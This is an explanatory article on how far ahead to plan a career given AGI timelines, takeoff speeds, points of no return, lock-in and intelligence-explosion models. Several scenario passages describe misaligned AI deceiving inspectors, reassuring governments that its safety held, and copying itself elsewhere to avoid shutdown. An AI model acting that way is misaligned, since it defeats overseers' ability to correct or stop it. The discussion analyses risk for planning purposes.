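# How far ahead to plan a career if AGI is coming: fast takeoff, slow takeoff and the years after AGI

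## AGI, takeoff speed and the planning horizon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Some people who expect it within a few years want their careers to influence how it goes, and must decide how far ahead to plan. For example, a student in late 2026 who expects AGI around 2032 might be choosing between a six-year doctorate and a job now in AI policy. The doctorate would begin in autumn 2027 and end in 2033. The student could do five or six years of policy work before AGI, but would contribute only what they could publish along the way if they chose the doctorate. If work matters only when it has results before AGI, the student should take the job.

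That reasoning rests on an assumption people seldom state, that work done after AGI arrives cannot matter. Suppose the value of a career is V = Σ wₜxₜ, where xₜ is what the person gets done in year t and wₜ is how much work done in that year can still matter. Treating AGI as a deadline sets wₜ to zero for every year after 2032. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes a calculation of this kind about writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact and that there is about a one in five chance AI transforms the world sooner, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value. This calculation gives the book no value if the transformation comes first. Ord's wording is milder, however, saying that plans which mature afterwards "are likely to be significantly disrupted". A disrupted plan can still be worth something, and the student's choice may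 depend on how much. If the years after 2032 keep even a moderate weight, a doctorate that makes the student more effective through the 2030s could be a better choice than the job.

### Milestones that can be years apart

The student's date is less definite than it looks, because people attach the word AGI to different events.

One of these is automated AI R&D, when AI systems can do all of AI research and development without human researchers. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls its version of this milestone the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human team in the world with no AI. An earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", applies the same test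 to software engineers alone (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Definitions of AGI vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the word for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than matching skilled people. At the other extreme, Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued the frontier systems of the time already qualified. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for it from the valley, but once in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it.

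Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at large, because he wants to know the date by which work on AI must have had its effect. His examples are AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. When a commenter objected that these examples are vague and could happen at different times, he agreed, but said he knew of no crisper definition that would serve the purpose.

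Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at essentially all cognitive work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Years could separate any two of these. A system might outperform every AI researcher and still be poor at running a clinical trial. A company might own an AGI while hospitals, courts and building sites carry on much as before. Getting from AGI to superintelligence takes further research, which could go quickly or stall. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, give only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the capability milestones to follow one another quickly once AI takes over AI research, but in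 *Quickly, There's No Time* he still keeps separate timelines for the arrival of a capability, its effects in the physical world and the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome much. So when the student says "AGI around 2032", it matters a great deal which of these events the student means.

### Three meanings of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence or a transformed world. People who disagree about its speed often have different endpoints in mind, which causes a lot of confusion.

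Many writers measure takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, as cited by the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories fit the present debate badly, because hardly anyone's plans depend on whether takeoff lasts an hour or a week. For career planning, it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if it lasts from weeks to about two years, and slow if it lasts from many years to decades.

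Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of takeoff, measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends at about the point where the one from AGI to superintelligence begins, so a long takeoff on his measure gives the student extra years before AGI and none after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* warns that a "slow" takeoff could still be steep, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down.

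Economists and policy people more often mean the time until AI has transformed the economy. This depends on how fast firms adopt the technology, what regulators allow and how quickly robots and power stations can be built, so it may not match the pace of AI capabilities. Superintelligence could exist in a few data centres in 2034 while most people's working lives looked much as they had in 2030. A student who estimated the time left from the state of the economy would then be badly wrong.

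Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a third measure, based on world output. In Christiano (2018), *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

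"Slow" here means only that growth passes through a stage that is already extraordinary before it accelerates further. A simple model in the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is the sum of human output and AI output. Human output is fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year, which gives the following figures.

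| Year | AI output | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 150% |

World output almost doubles between year −4 and year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The first one-year doubling follows between year 0 and year 1. This takeoff barely counts as slow under Christiano's test, yet annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when world output was only 1.5, before any four-year doubling was complete, and the takeoff would count as fast. People living through the two cases might not notice much difference.

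In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano disagrees with the other side mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. If takeoff is slow in his sense, much of the change comes before AGI, but that does not by itself guarantee a quiet decade afterwards. Someone who hears that a slow takeoff is likely needs to check which kind of slowness the speaker meant before concluding that there will be plenty of time after 2032.

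### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts for AGI run from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. In March, Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He kept that median in an August interview with Wiblin but could not rule out arrival within nine months. Ord also notes that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year window. The latest date comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. Its median was 2050 for AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional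 in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

The early forecasts changed a lot in one autumn. In April the AI Futures Project still reported medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for the Automated Coder, a much weaker milestone. The largest cause of the change was a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary,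 so outsiders mostly cannot check the figure. Lifland and colleagues concede that in August even their most aggressive model put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. After a miss that large, the model's next forecast should also have wide error bars.

Others who have looked at the same news are more cautious. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the extrapolations more broadly. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and finds that the gap grew between June and October. Recent experience also counts against the slowest forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months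 of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Eighteen months of results are weak evidence about a date 24 years away, but they are a reason not to rely on 2050. The student's 2032 and dates ten years later both fall well inside the range that informed people defend.

### Planning past AGI

The doctorate is largely an investment in career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections, reputation and savings that raise what a person can achieve later. The job would build some too. 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit that published *Why AGI could be here soon*, holds that working at an AI organisation is often the best way both to gain relevant career capital and to have an impact soon. The value of either investment depends on the student's planning horizon, the furthest date at which a plan's results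 still get substantial weight in choosing it. For a person who treats AGI as a deadline, that date is the day AGI arrives.

The student could have two reasons to plan past 2032. The first is that AGI may come later than the student expects. Ord's case for slow projects, including a PhD, relies on this possibility. So does the advice that Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, gave in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi. Todd set out scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. The second reason is that important decisions could still be open after AGI arrives, so the student might have reason to plan past 2032 even if they were certain that AGI would arrive that year.

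80,000 Hours builds this possibility into its advice. It allows three to five years until AGI and expects unusually impactful opportunities to continue for one to ten years after that, so it plans for a period of 4 to 15 years. If AGI arrives in 2032, the same allowance means the student's horizon would end between 2033 and 2042. The student would finish the doctorate in 2033, which would leave between zero and nine years to use it. The range of one to ten years is a judgement, and the choice between the doctorate and the job depends heavily on it.

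The argument for planning beyond AGI needs four premises, and all of them have to hold together:

1. The arrival of AGI does not settle the outcome. Who holds power, whether people keep control of AI systems and how societies use them all remain open questions on that day.
2. Settling those questions takes years, long enough for work that matures after AGI to reach them.
3. People keep some influence over the answers during those years.
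4. The skills and positions that people build now keep some of their value after AGI, when AI can do most of the same cognitive work.

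## When the chance to influence the outcome ends

People who treat AGI as a deadline deny the first premise, that the outcome is still open when AGI arrives. A 2020 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, seems at first to make the deadline even stricter. Many people had reasoned that a career plan that takes a long time to produce results is a bad idea because AI might take over the world before then. Kokotajlo replied that the date of takeover is too late to use as the deadline. By the time an AI had firm political control, gave people orders and held a monopoly on violence, people might have lost the power to stop it years before. He argued that the date that matters for a career is the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He quotes Ord making the same point about climate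 change, where the effects come so late that the useful date is the last one on which action still helps.

Kokotajlo sketches three ways this could happen. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that it still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend). Other groups will soon have their own version and will deploy it, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only available defence is another unaligned AI. An unaligned AI might take years to conquer the world, but the chance to prevent that ended before anyone released one.

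Much weaker systems could also end the chance to influence the outcome. Suppose narrow AIs spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff, while their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. So many people are making money that politicians cannot slow development or keep AIs out of positions of power. A political movement needed to start earlier, when the opposition was weaker. Because the point of no return can come early even in a slow takeoff, a slow takeoff does not by itself give the student more time.

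In the remaining scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with more money and data use it so effectively that politics becomes completely tribal, and no government or AI project takes the risks seriously. The people who worry about AI might also fall out with each other, or become worse at working out what is true.

These are sketches, and Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for them. The two political ones are also less final than the name "point of no return" suggests. A government that refuses to restrict AI in 2030 might change its mind after an accident in 2031. Still, the argument counts against the doctorate. One early commenter concluded that most graduate school looks like a poor plan for anyone with short timelines, because the credential takes several years of relatively unimportant work.

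The student may not be able to wait for warning signs in the economy, because these could come too late, as Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Faster growth requires certain AI abilities and then time for firms to put them to use. A point of no return may require different abilities and a different delay, so there is no strong reason to expect the two at the same time. A single AI that guides a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day, whereas automating ordinary jobs requires AI that costs less than the workers. The delays could differ because new factories take years to build, while Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. An unaligned AI might not need to conquer anything at first. If it could convince governments that the method used to make it safe had worked, delay would be to its advantage.

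Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people elsewhere could do little to change which cultures would dominate, but he warns against relying heavily on such analogies. Christiano, who discussed the argument with him, still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return.

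But Kokotajlo's definition allows the point of no return to come after AGI, and he accepts that it could come years after growth accelerates. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, its developers can control it reasonably well, and several governments and companies have systems of similar strength, so that none can dominate the others. People could still change the outcome in 2035, and perhaps in 2045, so the student would have years of useful work left after AGI. The first premise is therefore true in only some futures, and a person who gives every year after AGI zero value has ruled out the futures where it is true without an argument.

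### A curve instead of a date

Another reader objected that there is no such date to find, because a point of no return exists only relative to what particular people are able to do. The reader's example was catching a falling 1 kg ball in a net. If the net can hold a ball with a momentum of 20 kg·m/s, the last chance to catch it comes after about two seconds, and a net twice as strong allows about four. Real influence is also much messier. The reader argued that people lost a little of it in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and a little when OpenAI was founded. Someone who is pessimistic about AI should think most of the loss has already happened.

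Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative to a group of people. He added that he measures the loss against the influence the group has now, so earlier losses do not count, and the point comes when most of that influence is gone. His original post also allowed that the loss could be gradual, taking several years, and could already be under way.

This reply works well if influence collapses quickly, but if it declines slowly, any date for the point of no return is arbitrary. Suppose the student's influence falls by 10% a year from 2026. Half of it is gone by 2033 and nine tenths by 2048, so two reasonable definitions of "mostly" give dates 15 years apart.

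A curve avoids this problem, and the yearly weights wₜ in the sum for the value of a career already form one. The person's period of influence is the years in which the curve is well above zero. Three possible curves, each starting at 1 in 2027 and using invented numbers, show how much the shape matters to the student.

In the first case, influence stays at 1 until AGI arrives in 2032, then drops to zero, so the student can't affect the outcome after finishing the doctorate in 2033.

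Influence could instead decline before AGI, as in Kokotajlo's two political scenarios. If it falls by a quarter each year, it will be at 24% of its 2027 level by 2032. About 58% of the total influence would come from 2027 through 2029, and only 13% after 2033. Even the policy job might be too slow in this case, because a student who needed two years to become useful would miss 44% of the total.

With a long tail, influence stays at 1 through 2032 and then falls by a tenth each year, to 0.35 in 2042. A little over half of the total comes after 2033. If the student could do nothing useful during the doctorate, the doctorate would need to make their later work nearly twice as effective to match the job. With the early decline, it would need to make that work about seven and a half times as effective, and with the cliff, no improvement would be enough.

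A person's influence over the outcome could also grow for a while. A third commenter pointed out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that later they will know more and be able to do more. Kokotajlo thinks it matters a lot whether small AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophe, and how many people are alarmed by then. If a serious but survivable accident in 2031 made governments willing to act, a year of policy work in 2032 might achieve more than a year in 2027. How influence changes over time will also vary from person to person. An engineer may have little influence over a system once a company has released it, while a lawyer could spend the next ten years arguing about who is liable for what it does.

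### How AGI could make lock-in possible

Influence over a feature of the future, such as who holds power, ends when that feature locks in, meaning that it becomes very hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a more careful definition, in which a feature locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. The paper judges stability from the standpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so a feature could lock in while everyone alive still thought it was undecided.

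Some writers avoid defining lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, because it is often unclear who counts as able to change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a ruler who could reform a society but never wants to. He also says there is no sharp line between lock-in and other events with lasting effects, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear for an event to count as lock-in.

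Past rulers who wanted their regimes to last forever failed. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other regimes changed because leaders died, new technologies spread new values, or the army joined a revolt. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove these causes of change, in three steps.

The first step is to preserve the regime's goals. A stored AI mind that had studied the intentions behind a constitution could answer questions that its writers never considered and the text doesn't cover. Engineers can protect the stored data by keeping several copies and going with the majority whenever the copies differ. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. A fire in one building could destroy all the copies there, so the regime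 would have to spread them around the world.

Next, the regime has to act on those goals, which requires AI systems that are aligned with them and stay aligned as they learn. It could regularly reset the systems to a tested state, have other systems supervise them, and start a fresh copy of the original whenever a difficult question came up. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of drift.

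Finally, the regime has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If AI systems run the army, the police and the power stations, a ruler no longer depends on human supporters who might change sides. Surveillance would also become cheaper. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched around the clock. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades.

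MacAskill adds other routes to lock-in. Medicine could keep the same leaders alive indefinitely, or a dictator could fill the government and the army with AI copies of himself. A regime that could choose the preferences of new minds could make its citizens loyal from the start, so it would not need to watch them. People might also use the technology on themselves, for example to make their faith immune to evidence. If defence became much easier than attack, whoever held territory or resources at that point could keep them, so lock-in would not require a world government.

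### How soon lock-in could follow AGI

Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that lock-in would be technically feasible after AGI, which doesn't show that it would happen soon. They say it might not be feasible immediately, because developing AI with the right kind of stability could take more time. For their strongest conclusion, they also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a common institution and give it the means to defend itself. They think disagreement between those powers is a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

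Some people who take the long-run future seriously are sceptical of the idea of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled much of that gap, but it deals more with whether lock-in is feasible than with how likely it is. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* but criticises its treatment of value lock-in.

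Yet lock-in could begin well before anyone has the technology to complete it. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are confident of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. If AGI speeds up technological and social change, leaders might face several upheavals within a few years. That would give them strong reasons to try to extend their rule, and measures they took just to survive the upheavals could make their power permanent.

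For career planning, a regime that holds power securely for 40 years is as final as one that lasts a million, because the student will have retired by the time it ends. Doubts about whether a regime could survive for millions of years are therefore only limited comfort. The student needs to know whether someone will entrench their power for a few decades, and how soon after AGI.

MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still open, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. About two thirds would remain in 2100, which fits poorly with the idea that AGI settles everything. But the figure is an average, and it would be the same if there were a one in three chance that everything is settled the day after AGI and a two in three chance that nothing is settled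 by 2100. The future could also stay open long after humans had lost any say in it, which the estimate doesn't measure.

### Two hard cases

Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and misaligned AI systems take over in 2034. Whether the outcome could still be changed when AGI arrived depends on what happened before the takeover. The two-year gap alone doesn't show that it could.

If every leading company had trained its systems with the same faulty method, nobody had a better one, and governments already trusted the results, then the point of no return might have been in 2031, before AGI. In that case, the student's work after the doctorate would not have changed the outcome. The two years before the takeover could still have seemed quite normal, because the systems would have gained more from reassuring people than from fighting them.

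In another version, inspectors catch a system deceiving them in early 2033. Governments could still shut down the data centres, but they argue until the autumn, and by then the systems have copied themselves elsewhere. The first premise is true here, because the outcome was open when AGI arrived. The student still gets almost no use from the doctorate, having finished it only months before the last chance to influence the outcome or just after it. With the policy job, they would have been in government for the whole argument. The case for planning further ahead therefore also needs the second premise, that settling the outcome takes years.

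In the other case, AGI arrives in 2032 and the major powers agree on a permanent constitution in 2047. Forethought published two papers on this idea in January 2026, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* and *AGI and World Government*. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make such a constitution last. The power would build an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution and give it authority over all military and police AI. It would then store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, but each would need to verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. That would require much better ways to understand what goes on inside an AI.

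The signing ceremony in 2047 might not be the point of no return either. If one country had gained an unbeatable lead by 2035, the negotiations might only have formalized what it had already decided, and the student would have had about two years after the doctorate to make a difference. If the negotiations could still change the outcome, the student would have had up to 14 years. Work done long before AGI could also have an effect by shaping the final text. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long-run future, if the country leads the world into superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their ideals. A policy researcher who drafted a good clause in 2029 might do something similar on a much smaller scale.

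Some influence could also remain after the signing. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except a few kinds that people endorse, such as changes that come from democratic votes or moral reflection. If citizens could still amend the constitution by voting, the student's curve would drop sharply in 2047 but not to zero.

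## How long it could take to get from AGI to superintelligence

The second premise, that settling the outcome takes years, is much less likely to hold if superintelligence follows soon after AGI. A system that outperforms every human at planning, negotiation and research could give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, or could take power itself. If AGI arrives in 2032 and superintelligence a year later, the student finishes the doctorate just as superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence takes until 2042, the student has nine years to use what they learned. The gap between AGI and superintelligence depends mostly on how fast AI research goes once AI systems do it themselves. Adoption, factories and regulation matter more for how quickly AI then changes the rest of the world.

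### How AI research could speed itself up

Suppose an AI company trains a system that can do all the work of its human researchers. The company already has enough chips to run many copies at once. Todd told 80,000 Hours that each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, which would expand the AI research workforce about a thousandfold.

These researchers cannot quickly get more chips, so they work on software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how capable an AI the company can build with a given amount of computing power, or compute. A software improvement lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips and train better ones, which then look for the next improvement. But the research also gets harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows and improves faster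 than the research gets harder.

To put this as a formula, let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. Let R be research effort, and let r be the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. In a simplified version of a standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, software improves at the rate

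dA/dt = R × A^(1 − 1/r)

If AI does all the research and doubling A also doubles R, then A can replace R in the formula, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). As A increases, this growth rate rises if r is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1.

The table shows what this means for ten doublings of software efficiency, a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes six months.

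| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | 511 years |

Nobody knows how much better software has to get to turn AGI into superintelligence. A thousandfold improvement is a little over six years of progress if efficiency triples every year. Tripling every year is a common estimate of the recent rate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

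Nobody knows which row of the table applies either. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, the threshold. However, the estimates of software progress they list range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.8, and the thousandfold improvement would take 12 years. The highest gives an r of about 2.1, and the improvement would take less than 20 months.

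The threshold also matters less if the first doubling is fast, and a thousandfold increase in the workforce could make that doubling much quicker than six months. If it took two months, every time in the table would be a third as long, and even with r at 0.8 the improvement would take only about four years. Progress would slow throughout, but it would start so fast that the student would still have little time.

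### Forethought's estimates and the three loops

According to Todd, the research group Forethought has estimated that this feedback loop could quite plausibly fit about five years of AI progress into one. If getting from AGI to superintelligence would take about five years at the recent pace, it would take about a year with the feedback loop.

How far the loop could go depends on how much better software can get before it reaches a limit. Forethought's main work on this is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). To estimate the limit, they interviewed people about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the guesses. In a comment on the paper, one author called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than in their simulations, so it is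 fair to put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A higher limit wouldn't necessarily make the first year faster, but it would make progress less likely to stop short of superintelligence.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. The two chip loops are slower, because a factory has to make each new design before anyone can use it, and expanding production takes new factories. If the software loop never starts or soon stalls, the other two could still produce an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid increase in AI capabilities that AI itself drives. It might start more gradually and then become very fast. Davidson and colleagues estimate that there are 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of room for growth before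 physical limits, so plenty would remain even if software alone could improve no further.

If the software loop fails, the student might therefore have several years that seem uneventful and then end suddenly. The failure would also change who has power in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, whereas an explosion that needs chip production would involve many countries and industries.

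### The AI Futures Project's odds

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates takeoff in stages. Takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next stage ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, and so can do all of AI research. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, meaning its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

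In some simulations the last stage takes a few months, while in others the intelligence explosion dies down and needs more compute to continue. The fastest simulations usually depend on research taste. If taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capabilities can take less time than the one before, even without more compute. Better coding helps less and less by then, because the project can already code more experiments than it has chips to run.

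With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy. He also thought companies with a huge supply of AI labour would shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

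In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasting model to account for a step they had overlooked, that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from a new algorithm. This made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. They noted that they could have missed other steps. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, allowed for this in a quarter of his simulations by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at almost everything. He also set maximum lengths for this period, because the model ignores the automation of chip research. He gave equal weight to maximums of two, five and ten years and to no maximum. He thinks that modelling chips properly would make a period of more than five years quite unlikely.

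Lifland's odds are for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The Automated Coder would probably arrive before AGI, so the student would probably have less time between AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence came three years after the Automated Coder, and AGI came halfway between them, the student would have 18 months.

It is hard to know how much to trust the model. Kokotajlo, who helped build it, considers it the best available but trusts it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines, since few people have studied takeoff and nobody understands it well. The model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out. Lifland and colleagues have since reduced their reliance on that parameter by adding two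 other methods, but these mainly help predict when the Automated Coder will arrive and are much less useful for predicting what happens afterwards.

### Reasons to expect years

The most common objection to a fast software explosion is that researchers need chips to run experiments, and a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of its products, with most of the rest going to experiments.

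How much the need for experiments slows AI researchers depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research today. If they can replace each other fairly easily, a thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort about 32-fold. If they are about as hard to substitute as two stages of a production line, the same increase less than doubles research effort. The need for experiments also raises the value of r required for progress to speed up. In the easier case, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 41%, so r would have to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive.

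Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, has a different reason to expect a slower explosion. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he distinguished AI as a tool, which makes human researchers more productive, from AI as a population, which comes up with ideas itself and can grow as fast as a company can copy it. Tools can improve enormously without causing explosive growth, as when computer-aided design replaced drawing circuits by hand and made chip designers far more productive. Shah thinks AI still contributes to research mostly as a tool, and that even a superhuman coder would have ideas about only one part of the work.

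He does expect a population of AI researchers eventually, but he expects the first ones to be expensive and inefficient, so getting from the first automated researcher to a full explosion would take years rather than months. Suppose the first automated researcher costs ten times as much as a human one, and a company needs it to cost a tenth as much as a human before it can run enough copies to transform the pace of research. The cost then has to fall a hundredfold, which would take a little over four years if it fell threefold each year, or two years if it fell tenfold each year. The student would have some time after AGI, but perhaps not a decade.

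This argument is weaker if the first AI to match human researchers is already cheap. Todd's figure of 10 million researchers per company assumes something like this. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave a reason to doubt it in 2025. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that AI was only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks with many steps. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on work that human brains are well suited to.

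Erdil doubts that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. He thinks a researcher's job is messier than just coding and reasoning, so automating it would not be much easier than automating remote work in general, which he expected to take about 20 years. He also thinks that the need for experiments and data would hold research back, and that many important software improvements only work at large scale, so they would stop coming if compute stopped growing. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

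Yet Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong", and said that if they fail, a software-only explosion is about as likely as not. He also thinks an explosion is plausible once AI has automated much of the economy and can build many more chips. On his view, the gap after AGI would last as long as that takes. He didn't estimate how long, but factories and power stations take years to build.

Research could also speed up without bringing superintelligence closer, if only some parts of it improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and give the example of training with two necessary steps, only one of which AI helps to improve. Suppose each step uses half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total compute needed falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on that step achieves almost nothing.

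The capabilities that help make AI software more efficient are narrower than those most of the economy needs. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. It might become far better than any human at making training cheaper but remain mediocre at running a company or judging a legal dispute, in which case it would not be superintelligent. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from much less data, and the broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.

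### The evidence from 2026

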